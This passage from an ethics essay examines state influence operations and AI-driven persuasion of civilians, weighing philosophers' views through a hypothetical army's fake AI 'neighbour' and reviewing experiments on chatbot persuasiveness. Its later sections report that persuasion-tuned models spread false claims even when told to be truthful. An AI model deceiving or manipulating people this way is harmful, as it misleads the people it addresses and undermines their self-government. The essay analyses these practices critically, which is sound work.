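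Fabre is also wary of impersonation. Rhiannon Neilsen proposed that a state could stop atrocities by hacking the perpetrators' systems and sending their troops false orders, so long as it never impersonated the head of state. Fabre broadly supports such operations. She would allow a state to falsify information about supplies or the location of victims, but not to forge the orders of any official, because soldiers who have received forged orders before may not believe a genuine order to cease fire. AI imitations of voices and writing styles make this worry more pressing.

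Fabre's exchange with Ron Dudai raises the issue of scale. Dudai argued that states fighting insurgents recruit so many informants that people in a community stop trusting one another, and that rebels punish the informants and their relatives. Fabre concedes that mass recruitment is unjustifiable to the extent that it does this damage, but adds that giving it up could also lead to deaths. Filling a village with invented neighbours could have similar effects if people discovered them, so an operation that looks proportionate when it targets one shopkeeper may not be proportionate when it targets a whole district.

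### Neither war nor policing

Miller discusses persuasion directly in *Cognitive warfare: an ethical analysis* (2023). He identifies two characteristic harms. One is psychological harm, which he defines broadly enough to include false beliefs induced to undermine a person's "self-mastery". The other is damage to institutions, such as the loss of public trust in elections. In theory either could become serious enough to count as war, for example if manipulation led to violent insurrections and the collapse of a political order. Miller thinks that neither has reached that level so far, and that cognitive warfare is either part of an ordinary war or a form of conflict short of war. Cognitive warfare is also covert action when a state hides its role.

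Miller thinks just war theory mostly does not fit covert cognitive warfare, which is meant to harm an enemy state without starting a war and may have aims wider than defending territory and independence. Law enforcement is no better a model, because covert cognitive warfare is more or less by definition illegal in the country it targets, and the people who conduct it are not trying to enforce any law. Yet Miller believes it is sometimes justified, as when a democracy's security agencies use it against officials of an authoritarian state who are doing the same to them.

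He therefore places most covert cognitive warfare under dirty hands, where an official does something wrong in itself to secure a greater public good. An act typically belongs there if it has at least one of these features:

- It deliberately inflicts serious harm on an innocent person.
- It deliberately inflicts harm on a guilty person that is grossly disproportionate to his guilt.
- It breaks a morally justified law.

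Miller's standard examples of dirty hands are torturing a terrorist suspect for information and the Stuxnet cyberattack on an Iranian nuclear facility. A soldier who kills within the rules of a just war does not have dirty hands, and neither does a police officer who uses lawful force to make an arrest. A dirty act wrongs the person it seriously harms, whether or not it is justified all things considered.

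This changes what the army owes the shopkeeper. He would have no complaint about Karim if he were liable to deception, but if the army has dirty hands, he has one even if the officers made the right decision. He could then reasonably expect an explanation or compensation. Miller asks how a democracy can hold people to account for covert action. This is especially hard with persuasion, because the victim of a successful operation doesn't know he has anything to complain about.

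The category implies that a justified operation may still involve a wrong, but it doesn't determine which operations are justified. It also doesn't cover every message. The selected facts, which the army sends under its own name, might not seriously harm anyone or break a justified law. For the harder cases, at least when persuasion is part of a just war, Miller asks the familiar questions of what harm the technique does, whether a less harmful one would work, and whether the good it achieves is great enough to justify that harm. He thinks discrimination matters much less when the intended harm is neither death nor serious injury, a claim that depends on what makes someone a fair target for deception.

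Miller's account of spying adds a principle of reciprocity, which has no counterpart in just war theory. Its backward-looking version lets a state that has suffered unjustified espionage respond in kind, so long as it does no more harm than it suffered and has a legitimate purpose such as national security. The forward-looking version is tit for tat, meant to move states towards an agreement under which they rarely spy on one another. Neither version transfers easily to persuasion. A state that spies on a hostile government at least affects the government that wronged it. If it answers propaganda by deceiving that country's civilians, it retaliates against people who probably had no part in the propaganda. Tit for tat also works only if the other government knows who is responding and why, so covert persuasion is poorly suited to it.

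### The case against calling it war

Cibralic would avoid the word "war" when discussing persuasion unless there is already an armed conflict. She accepts that information can be a weapon in a war, as when an army fighting insurgents writes to villagers. She gives four reasons for not applying the word to campaigns such as Russia's interference in the 2016 US election.

Cibralic's first reason is the risk of escalation. If a propaganda campaign counts as an armed attack, the target state may respond with military force, even though the campaign caused no physical damage. If it counts as an ongoing war, people will assume the threshold for using force has already been crossed. She calls the label an "intellectual cheat", because it licenses force without the moral justification that starting a war requires.

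She also warns that categories can sustain themselves, drawing on the philosopher Ian Hacking's account of "looping kinds". Hacking's example is multiple personality disorder. After the first diagnosis in the late nineteenth century, psychiatrists looked for the condition and told people about it, and people then interpreted their own experiences in its terms. Cibralic fears that "information warfare" could likewise become part of institutions that reinforce it, so that a good argument would no longer be enough to remove it. Congress's order to define cognitive warfare may be a step in that direction.

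Cibralic argues that the label "information warfare" can mislead even if it is meant only as a metaphor. Some war metaphors are harmless because nobody takes them literally, as when a football match is called a battle. But influence campaigns are close enough to real conflict, and enough experts say they are part of it, that people may well take the label literally and think a warlike response is appropriate.

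Finally, the label suggests a coordinated enemy where there may be none. The Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, anonymous trolls and domestic conspiracy theorists can repeat one another's stories without following a common plan. Some campaigns are coordinated, such as Operation Infektion, in which the Soviet Union spread the lie that the United States had created AIDS. Cibralic asks only that people prove coordination rather than assume it.

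These are strong reasons for governments not to describe every hostile post as an act of war. Alexandra has a similar worry about the Pentagon's proposal to abandon the "obsolete peace/war binary", since blurring the two makes competition more likely to turn violent. But these reasons mostly concern how a country should respond to influence. They do not show that a country conducting an influence campaign may ignore the limits that the ethics of war would place on it. Cibralic suggests in a footnote that we should eventually build a theory of influence, perhaps with a structure similar to that of the ethics of war. She wants to avoid the permissions that come with war, and we can borrow the restrictions without them.

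### Sovereignty and self-determination

Some lawyers treat foreign influence as a violation of sovereignty rather than as war. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not intervene in matters that another state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political system. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts concluded that using social media to interfere in an election is not intervention in this sense, because it is not coercive. To be coercive, it would have to be capable of compelling a state to do something it would not otherwise do, but voters are free to ignore a message.

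Ohlin prefers to say that Russia violated Americans' right of self-determination. As Cibralic explains his argument, democratic deliberation depends on protected freedom of thought, speech and the press, and on unrestricted access to information. These protections exist for members of the political community, and electoral law keeps outsiders from taking part. The Russians got around this law by posing as Americans. If Americans had written the same posts, any corruption would have come from within the community and would not have replaced its will with an outsider's.

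One difficulty is that lawyers usually apply self-determination to peoples who want a state of their own or who live under colonial or similar rule, and Americans do neither. Another, raised by Cibralic, is that Americans themselves chose to spread the posts. Ohlin could reply that they did so only because they did not know who had written them. Cibralic grants that this is possible but says it is not enough to show that anyone undermined self-determination.

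Cibralic dismisses the reply too quickly. If people would have rejected a message had they known its source, their passing it on is weak evidence that they were governing themselves. Alexandra is closer to Ohlin here. He treats self-determination as a form of free association, which includes the freedom to exclude people. Outsiders may offer a people information, but they may not join in its decisions. This explains what is distinctively wrong with secret foreign interference in an election, even if Cibralic is right that the deception would also be wrong if it were domestic.

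The principle is less useful in the shopkeeper's village, where the insurgents may allow no elections or open debate. The philosopher David Luban argues that self-determination is valuable only where a community has a real chance to shape its own affairs. An army might say that it is trying to give the villagers that chance, but it would still have to explain why it needed an invented villager to do so.

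### Rebuilding just war theory for information

In *Just Information Warfare* (2016), the philosopher of technology Mariarosaria Taddeo tried to repair just war theory. She argued that the traditional theory assumes physical violence against people and objects, so it gives little guidance on attacks that damage only data or software. She proposed combining it with Luciano Floridi's information ethics, which holds that everything that exists as information, including databases and people, has at least a minimal claim to exist and flourish. Floridi calls the environment made up of all these things the "infosphere".

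Under Taddeo's three principles, a state may wage information warfare only against things that endanger or disrupt the infosphere, and may do so to preserve the infosphere's well-being but not to improve it. Something that damages the infosphere in this way loses its protection, much as an aggressor does in ordinary just war theory.

Critics have attacked both halves of the theory. Philip Brey argued in 2008 that Floridi had given no convincing reason to think information objects have value in themselves, and that these objects matter because of what they mean to people. Edward Barrett argued in 2015 that the traditional criteria could already guide military cyber operations, which would make a new foundation unnecessary.

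Taddeo was mainly concerned with attacks on information systems, but her principles can also be applied to persuasion. Unlike the law of war, they would count the corruption of what a village knows as damage even if nobody was physically harmed. They also seem to condemn Karim, since the shopkeeper poses no danger to the infosphere and an invented neighbour does. The ban on improving the infosphere would stop an army from flooding a peaceful district with messages because it disliked the opinions there. The word "preserve" is the weak point, because any government can describe its own propaganda as repairing damage the enemy has done. If Brey is right, we could explain what is wrong with Karim by what he does to the shopkeeper and his neighbours, without giving rights to data.

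### Which principles survive without the war?

Necessity and proportionality can still apply without the war framework, because both also govern police work and self-defence. Miller illustrates proportionality with a police officer who can stop a fleeing pickpocket only by shooting him in the leg. The shot is necessary but wrong, because the crime is too minor. Similarly, inventing Karim might be the only way to get villagers to report petty smugglers, but the smuggling would be too minor to justify it.

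Necessity becomes stricter outside war. Miller argues that necessity is a family of principles that each combine a purpose with a duty to minimise harm, but differ over whose harm counts. Police officers have to minimise harm to the suspect as well as to bystanders. Soldiers in an ambush do not have to spare enemy fighters and may try to kill as many as they can, so military necessity mainly protects bystanders. Persuasion aims at civilians, so a rule that ignored harm to the target would leave out the people who most need protection. The police version suits the shopkeeper's case better because it requires the army to choose the message that harms him least.

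The principle could also be weakened by defining necessity too loosely. In 2016 David Anderson, who reviewed Britain's terrorism laws, defended the bulk collection of data partly on the ground that the alternatives were often "less effective, more dangerous, more resource-intensive, more intrusive or slower". Miller points out that this idea of necessity is very permissive, since a method can pass merely by being cheaper than the alternatives. AI persuasion would nearly always pass such a test. Sending an officer to talk honestly to each shopkeeper is slow and expensive, but that does not make it necessary to send Karim.

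Discrimination also applies, in a different form. Police presume that each person is innocent and need reasonable suspicion before they treat him otherwise, rather than sorting people into soldiers and civilians by uniform. On this model, an army would need evidence about a particular shopkeeper before it deceived him, and living in a district that supported the insurgents would not be enough. This standard is hard to meet with a leaflet drop but easier with an AI system that addresses people one at a time. The army would have to gather the evidence lawfully, however, and a system that searches everyone's posts for grounds to deceive them invades the privacy even of people it never deceives.

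The traditional view lets soldiers on both sides fight as equals, whatever their cause. This permission does depend on war. Miller notes that police and criminals have no such equality. If the norms of war don't apply to persuasion, propagandists serving an unjust cause cannot defend themselves by saying they followed the same rules as everyone else.

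## Which people may be targeted?

A lawful air strike may kill civilians, but it would work just as well if they had all left beforehand. An influence campaign depends on civilians because it works by changing their minds. The doctrine of double effect might excuse a reprisal against the shopkeeper as a side effect of the army's plan, but it cannot excuse the false belief that Karim gives him, because the plan depends on changing his mind.

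Michael Gross (2017), who studies the ethics of war, described this shift in a lecture on "soft war", his term for tactics such as cyberattacks, sanctions and propaganda. He said that civilians who suffer in ordinary fighting are collateral damage, whereas some soft tactics target them intentionally. Iskandar, in *Collateral Deception*, finds that ethical frameworks for military deception deal mainly with combatants and give little guidance on civilians. He proposes adapting Bellaby's ladder of escalation to cover civilians. The term "collateral" fits the civilians who happened to believe General Patton's speeches in 1944 better than it fits the shopkeeper, who is an intended target.

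Even in ordinary war, the immunity of civilians is hard to explain. Lazar calls it the most widely endorsed moral constraint on fighting, and reports that some theorists now derive it entirely from necessity, arguing that attacking civilians is never necessary and so never justified. Even if that argument holds for killing, it would not protect civilians from persuasion, because influencing them can be necessary. Only the shopkeeper can decide to stop selling from his shop, so an army that wants him to stop has to influence him somehow. Any protection he has against Karim must therefore come from a right of his own.

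### Is honest persuasion exempt?

One reply is that an army does not use people merely as means unless it deceives or manipulates them. If it gives the shopkeeper honest reasons, he makes the decision himself. Discrimination would then restrict only deception and manipulation, so an army could address anyone honestly.

Democracies already act roughly as if this were true. Cibralic observes that they let foreigners try to influence their publics, at least to an extent, and counts this openness among their core strengths. Skerker finds the Voice of America's broadcasts largely unproblematic, even though people in repressive countries took a risk by listening on banned radios. He compares the broadcasts to a temptation, and thinks offering them is permissible because nobody forced people to listen and they could weigh the risk for themselves. The army's selected facts do not fully meet this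 standard because they leave out the burned shops, which the shopkeeper would need to consider when weighing the risk of refusing to pay.

A true message from an open sender can still wrong its audience. In September 1941 Hitler ordered the execution of 100 civilians for every German soldier killed by Yugoslav partisans. The threat was sincere, but Skerker condemns it on the ground that people may not threaten to do what they have no right to do. This example does not refute the reply, because a threat coerces people rather than persuading them, but it does mean that an "honest" message must be more than a true one from an open sender.

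Miller raises a more difficult problem in his paper on cognitive warfare. He distinguishes public speech, where everyone knows who is speaking and that others are hearing the same thing, from messages that a sender tailors to millions of individuals through apparently private channels. He holds that nobody has a moral right to send such messages, and that governments ought to combat them. He is thinking of bots and of firms like Cambridge Analytica, which profiled voters, but an AI system that writes a different signed letter to every shopkeeper does something similar. It might stress prices to one man and religion to his neighbour, and neither would see both arguments. The army could answer much of this objection by publishing every version.

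Miller also denies that foreigners have a right to address another country's public on politics through the mass media. He holds that the citizens jointly have a right to listen or refuse, and that their elected representatives may refuse on their behalf. He uses this argument to defend banning the Russian state channel Russia Today. The argument gives much less support to a ban by an authoritarian government, which has no mandate to refuse on its citizens' behalf. It is therefore compatible with honest broadcasts to people who live under such governments, as long as those people are free to switch the broadcasts off.

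So the reply is mostly right. An army needs special justification for choosing whom to deceive, but not for choosing civilians as the audience of an honest public message. It still has to consider what might happen to those civilians as a result.

### Who is liable to deception?

On Skerker's account, people forfeit the right to honest dealing by plotting against the rights of others, or waive it by entering a contest in which everyone expects tricks. They can lose the right to respect in the same ways. That right rules out manipulation that harms them or violates their other rights. Forfeiture permits deception only where it is necessary to stop the wrongdoing. In 1943 British officers put false invasion plans on a corpse and let it wash ashore in Spain, where they expected German intelligence to learn of the plans. The German officers had no grounds for complaint, because their own job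 was to deceive people.

An ordinary villager who lives among insurgents and hopes they win has neither plotted with them nor entered a contest. But the shopkeeper supplies them. Gross suggests a sliding scale for such people, on which liability grows with involvement in the fighting. Robin (2024), in *Are propagandists combatants?*, uses the scale to distinguish fighters, civilians who join in the fighting, civilians who support it indirectly, and civilians who take no part. She counts people who only make propaganda as indirect supporters. Their enemies may not kill them, but may destroy their equipment or detain them where necessary. Someone liable to detention for helping a war effort is presumably also liable to some deception.

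A shopkeeper who gladly supplies the insurgents might belong in that third group, but one who supplies them because they burn the shops of people who refuse is one of their victims. Their financial records may be identical. Robin recommends choosing the more protective category when a person's status is in doubt, so an army following her advice would treat both shopkeepers as non-liable until it learned more.

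Undercover policing raises the same problem on a smaller scale. *Review of "The Ethics of Undercover Policing"* discusses the philosopher Christopher Nathan's view that criminals make themselves liable to deception that prevents their crimes. In the review's example, an officer, Paul, infiltrates a gang run by Derek. Derek has no grounds for complaint when he learns the truth. Paul may also deceive Derek's mother, who thinks her son's business is legal, but only as a lesser evil. Her deception has to be milder than what Derek may face, and the police may owe her reparation afterwards.

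Neilsen (2023), in *Cyber Intelligence and Influence*, describes a case similar to the mother's. In March 2023 Ukrainian hackers sent fabricated emails to the wife of a Russian air force colonel accused of ordering the killing of 600 civilians in Mariupol. The hackers persuaded her to organise a "Patriotic Photoshoot", which helped reveal the identities of the pilots in his regiment. If she had no part in her husband's alleged crimes, the hackers needed a lesser-evil justification for deceiving her, and they had a fairly good one. Deceiving thousands of shopkeepers would be harder to justify, because each of them has a separate complaint and deceiving any one of them does little to defeat the insurgents.

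The review objects that Nathan bases liability too narrowly on threats of harm. A man who designs a tax evasion scheme seems liable to be deceived by police, even if the lost money is spread so thinly that no one is noticeably worse off. The review suggests basing liability on criminality instead, or on the punishment a criminal deserves. That may suit the police, but it would be a bad rule for influence operations, where Nathan's narrower basis protects civilians better. Governments write the criminal law, and a government that outlawed all contact with its opponents could make anyone who spoke to them a legitimate target for deception.

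### Comics for children and counterfeit magazines

Skerker allows some exceptions for people who are not liable, including one for those whose reasoning has not fully developed. A parent may frighten a small child with a story about kidnappers, because a calm talk with statistics would not work. Skerker applies this exception to comic books that a US military task force gave to children in the Philippines in the mid-2000s to discourage teenagers from joining jihadist groups. He heard about them from an officer involved.

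*Comic Book Hero Spreads Counterterrorism Message* (Magnuson, 2008) very probably describes the same comics, a ten-part series that two US soldiers devised for the Sulu islands. The task force distributed about 600,000 copies there. The hero, Ameer, returns from working overseas to find his island full of violence, and puts on a mask to protect the innocent. The story draws on real events, including a March 2006 bombing that killed five people. When deliveries missed some areas, children tore out pages and traded them.

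Skerker thinks such comics were permissible and perhaps even a duty. The teenagers were poorly educated, so a plain pamphlet would probably not have held their attention, and the jihadists presumably did murder civilians. Adults have a natural duty to stop children from doing something so dangerous and corrupting. But he worries that the comics might prompt teenagers to stand up to recruiters when nobody was there to protect them. Magnuson reports one of the creators saying that the story ends with the community rising up to turn over the terrorists, which supports this worry. A teenager's own interests justify telling him not to join, but less easily justify encouraging him to help catch people who might kill him for it.

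The exception is also awkward because it makes immaturity a reason for targeting someone, when most rules of war give children extra protection. It is defensible only if the message serves the child's interests, not only the army's, and if the adults responsible for the child can find out who sent it. Skerker remarks that an army could distribute such comics with or without its name on them, but without the name, parents could not judge whether to trust the sender with their children. His point about poor education should not extend to adults, because an army could then claim the right to manipulate most of a poor village.

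His other exception is LC-Cassock, a CIA operation of the 1960s. The agency printed near-exact copies of German magazines and distributed them in East Germany. The copies included the usual socialist propaganda, but also accurate information about the West and about the failures of East German officials. The readers were not liable, and the CIA deceived them about who was publishing the magazines. Skerker is inclined to approve anyway, because the CIA used deception to undo an unjust deception. The readers would presumably have wanted the information, and could not have had it if the CIA had identified itself as the publisher. He asks, however, whether CIA officers would have protected readers from the East German secret police if the articles had led to protests.

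The obvious objection is that being lied to by their own state did not make East German readers fair targets for someone else's lies. Skerker's best answer is his general condition for rare exceptions, that the deceiver could justify his reasons to the people he deceives. Many East Germans might have accepted the CIA's explanation. But it is dangerous to let the deceiver guess whether they would, since almost every propagandist believes he is correcting someone else's lies.

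Karim fails this condition even though his report about the schoolteacher is true. The army could have sent the same report under its own name, because nobody was jamming its messages. Karim also misleads the shopkeeper about what his neighbours think and whether it is safe to speak, both of which the shopkeeper has to judge. If the shopkeeper later learned the truth, the army would find it hard to explain why he should have wanted to be deceived.

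### Culpable citizens in peace and war

Miller approaches the question of who may be targeted through culpability. He would sometimes let a democracy respond in kind to an enemy's cognitive warfare by targeting the officials responsible, but he finds it hard to decide who else may be targeted. Suppose two citizens of the hostile state praise its disinformation campaign to their friends and do nothing else to help. One believes the state's lies, while the other knows they are lies and approves. The second is more culpable, but in practice no outsider could tell the two apart. Telling combatants from civilians is much easier.

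Renzo (2021), in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, gives a reason to protect the first citizen. In his example, Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb, so Bianca prepares to kill Clint. Renzo argues that Al's liability can partly or wholly pre-empt Bianca's, so that in some cases only Al is liable to defensive harm. If an optical illusion had misled Bianca instead, nobody else's liability could pre-empt hers. Renzo is writing about physical defence, but if his principle also holds for deception, a state's enemies are permitted to deceive fewer of its citizens the more thoroughly the state itself has deceived them.

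In peacetime, Miller thinks three kinds of measure will probably be enough:

1. Defensive steps, such as banning the hostile state's propaganda from public channels at home.
2. Counter-narratives for the hostile state's population that are neither false nor manipulative.
3. Harmful measures against culpable people only, such as sending tailored disinformation to members of its security agencies.

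If these suffice, deceiving citizens who are not culpable is unnecessary, and he adds that it may backfire in the longer term. In a shooting war, however, more is at stake and the danger is immediate, so he calls for "a loosening of the restriction" on harming people who are not culpable. Since he thinks discrimination matters less for harms short of death or serious injury, he allows that deliberately spreading disinformation, propaganda or even hate speech among innocent civilians "might be morally justified under some circumstances".

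Miller limits his claim to a democracy fighting a just war. He assumes that the technique is wrongful in itself and still requires it to be necessary and proportionate. His example is a lie that destroys civilians' well-founded confidence that their forces can win. If the lie unintentionally causes deaths, it may still be excusable if it is necessary and proportionate. If the deaths are intended, it probably violates the principle of discrimination, and those who incite violence share responsibility with those who commit it.

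There is a good case for Miller's view, since many civilians would rather hear a lie that ended a war than live through another year of bombing. But he treats discrimination as mainly about how badly people are hurt. Soldiers may not rob civilians even when the stolen goods would help them win and nobody would be injured, partly because civilians' lives and property are not an army's to use. A lie to innocent people may sometimes be the lesser evil, as with Derek's mother, but that has to be shown for the particular lie. Loosening the discrimination requirement in general makes such lies too easy to justify.

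Hate speech is especially hard to justify. Skerker distrusts any appeal to hatred, fear or resentment, even for a good end, because people gripped by these emotions are hard to control and may attack someone innocent. Since this danger is foreseeable, an army that spreads hatred can hardly claim that the resulting violence was an accident.

Miller's boundary between peace and war is also less firm than it looks. He says in a parenthesis that the threat of a shooting war might be enough to loosen the rule, and hostile states can usually claim to see such a threat. Even his peacetime limit depends on a prediction that the three milder measures will work. If honest counter-narratives failed to reach anyone, the argument from necessity would not rule out government lies. The shopkeeper would be safer with a right not to be lied to that held whether or not honest campaigns worked.

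### Protecting institutions

An army could avoid some of this sorting by protecting institutions as well as people. The law of war protects a hospital regardless of whether each patient deserves protection. Skerker proposes a similar rule for influence operations, under which states may deceive to defend themselves but must not subvert other states' fair elections, truthful media, schools or public health systems. He argues that everyone has a duty to support these institutions, including in foreign countries, because they protect rights that people everywhere have.

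The rule covers some operations that a rule about liable people would miss. Suppose an army falsely tells enemy soldiers that the blood in their field hospitals is contaminated. The audience seems acceptable because soldiers are liable to deception, but as Skerker points out, the story could also make the public stop trusting the health system. Civilians who never received the message might then refuse transfusions.

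A rule about institutions is also comparatively easy to apply, because officers do not need to know anything about the person the AI system is talking to. They can instruct the system never to discuss voting procedures or the safety of a clinic, and then test whether it follows the instruction.

Skerker protects only just institutions, but the army deciding which ones are just will often be the army that wants to attack them. Hospitals raise a similar problem because they can lose their protection if a force uses them to harm its enemy, but an inspector can search a hospital for rockets. It is much harder to judge when a newspaper has published enough falsehoods to lose its claim to be truthful, and LC-Cassock depends on that judgement. A safer rule would protect all health services and voting procedures without exception, and would require a decision from outside the military before anyone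 imitated a newspaper or broadcaster.

Such a rule would not protect the shopkeeper. It would stop the army from telling him that the clinic belonged to the insurgents, but Karim does not attack an institution. The rule would help people least in places with few decent institutions.

### Can AI find the right people?

The most discriminate deceptions reach only the intended targets because of where the message is placed. If a state plants false orders in the networks of a regime that is preparing an atrocity, as Neilsen proposes, the orders will be read only by people who already have access to the plans, and those people are probably complicit. A persuasion campaign has no such filter, so its operators would have to pick individuals out of a population. AI might seem well suited to doing this.

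In a hypothetical district of 100,000 adults, 2,000 are liable to deception because they willingly help the insurgents. A classifier, which is software that sorts people into categories, analyses everyone's posts. It flags 90 per cent of the liable people, or 1,800, and 5 per cent of the other 98,000, or 4,900. Of the 6,700 people flagged, about 27 per cent are liable.

This is a great improvement on deceiving the whole district, where 98,000 people would be wrongly targeted. Yet almost three-quarters of the people on the list have done nothing to lose their protection. The classifier makes few mistakes per person, but non-liable people are so numerous that even a small error rate produces more of them than there are liable people to find. The share improves only when the rate of false flags becomes very low:

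| Non-liable people wrongly flagged | Number wrongly flagged | Total selected | Share who are liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,900 | 6,700 | 27% |
| 2% | 1,960 | 3,760 | 48% |
| 1% | 980 | 2,780 | 65% |
| 0.2% | 196 | 1,996 | 90% |

A second test with the same error rates would narrow the 6,700 to 1,620 liable people and 245 others, so 87 per cent of the final list would be liable. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both rely on the same posts. A different kind of evidence, such as a witness who saw a delivery, would be more useful.

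An army could not excuse deceiving the 4,900 as collateral damage, because it would be sending each of them a deception written for that person while knowing that most people on the list were not liable. Under Robin's rule for doubtful cases, someone with a 27 per cent chance of being liable should count as a protected civilian. Being on the list might justify a closer look at that person, but it would not justify contact from Karim.

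Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on somebody knowing who the 2,000 are. Without a reliable set of known cases, the army could not measure the classifier's errors. As Robin explains, Gross bases liability on things that others can observe, such as a person's occupation and the services he provides, and excludes his supposed intentions. Posts mostly reveal opinions, and a citizen who believes his government's lies may write the same sentence as one who knowingly endorses them. A system that learns from who responds to its messages would find the people who are easiest to persuade, who are not necessarily the ones who have done wrong.

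Messages also reach people who are not on the list. The Blog of the APA's *The Ethics of Slopaganda* (2026) describes how Iran's AI-made Lego animations spread around the world during its war with the United States and Israel. People also send screenshots of private conversations to their families, though these are less likely to go viral than a funny video. If each of the 6,700 people passed a message to three others who were not liable, it would reach 26,800 people and the liable share would fall to about 7 per cent. The new readers would also receive it from someone they trusted.

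The search also intrudes on the privacy of all 100,000 adults, because the system had to read their posts. McDonald, in *Information, Privacy, and Just War Theory*, argues that theorists of war usually treat such information as if collecting it raised no moral problem, although armies often get it by violating civilians' privacy. He describes a "privacy/targeting trade-off", in which collecting less information protects people's privacy but may lead soldiers to attack the wrong people. A great deal of surveillance may be justified when the alternative is bombing the wrong house. The case for surveillance is weaker when the information only helps an army choose whom to lie to, especially if the army could send everyone an honest message instead.

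Lists can also be kept after their original purpose has ended. The United States collected biometric data on Iraqis to identify insurgents, and kept the data after withdrawing its forces. According to McDonald, the US Army recognised that a side in Iraq's sectarian conflict could use it as a "hit list". A file naming 6,700 supposed helpers of the insurgents, 4,900 of them wrongly identified, would be just as dangerous in the wrong hands.

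## How much does AI persuasion change what people believe and do?

In a proportionality judgement, both the harm and the benefit depend on how far AI persuasion moves people and how long the change lasts. An army that deceived the 4,900 people its classifier wrongly flagged might argue that it did little harm because a few messages hardly change anyone's mind. If that were true, the benefit meant to justify the deception would also be small.

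In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies this division to chatbots. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because researchers pay participants to read a message or talk to a chatbot. The results are therefore better evidence of how a message affects people who receive it than of how many people would receive it outside the experiment.

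### A single conversation

In the usual experiment, participants rate their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, talk by text with a chatbot that argues for the statement, and then rate it again. A control group has no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, so an effect of ten points does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

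*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, in which 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about nine points. Talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

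People's opinions of candidates seem harder to shift than their opinions of policies, at least in the United States. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), had chatbots argue for one of the leading candidates in each of three national elections. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that, in the American experiment, about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Brewminate, an online magazine, reports shifts of about ten points in Canada and Poland. Political advertising usually has a smaller effect. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude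 models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

Armies already employ people to persuade, so they would also want to know whether AI does the job better. In *This House Debates AI*, an evaluation of an older open model, Llama 3.1, independent raters judged that the model won 51.2 per cent of its debates against experienced humans. Newer models do better, and on the more relevant measure of whether listeners change their minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched participants with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The humans included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared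 with a non-political chat, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further. The AI also beat professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points and ordinary members of the public by 8.2. Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours studying what the AI would have said in their place, and still trailed it by 4.1 points.

Most of the effect wore off. When the same researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. An army that wanted a shopkeeper to turn away insurgents for a month might therefore get much of the effect it wanted from a single conversation, but one conversation would do little for a long campaign. A patient army would try repeating the conversations, but nobody has yet shown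 whether repetition would sustain the change or add to it.

### Volume and accuracy

The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come mostly from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a version of the AI limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Because length and speed were restricted together, this test can't separate their effects. But across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect very closely. This lends some support to McKenna's worry about a flood of arguments for one side.

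Many of the claims that AI models make when persuading people are false. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims, mostly with a model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. They rated 81 per cent as accurate overall, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When they told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions produced an estimated 22 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent, or six or seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim per conversation in the average condition.

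Adding false claims does not seem to help a model persuade people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. On this evidence, a commander would not make a system more persuasive by ordering it to lie, but ordering it to be as persuasive as possible would still produce false claims. Telling it to be honest does not fully prevent them. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in a commentary quoted in Nature Asia (2025), note that the chatbots in the election experiments spread inaccuracies "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

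An army also can't rely on its audience to catch the errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Accuracy also varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders. So if the army asked a system to expand on its selected facts in conversation, whether the shopkeeper heard the truth would depend on which model the officers chose and how carefully they checked it.

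### Does it help to know the target?

If the fear appeal works, it is because the system has learned what worries the shopkeeper. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that personal information makes AI more persuasive. The study had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, and gave some opponents the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive, GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4 per cent of the time. Without the details, GPT-4's persuasiveness did not clearly differ from a human's. Human opponents who received the details did no better than those who had none.

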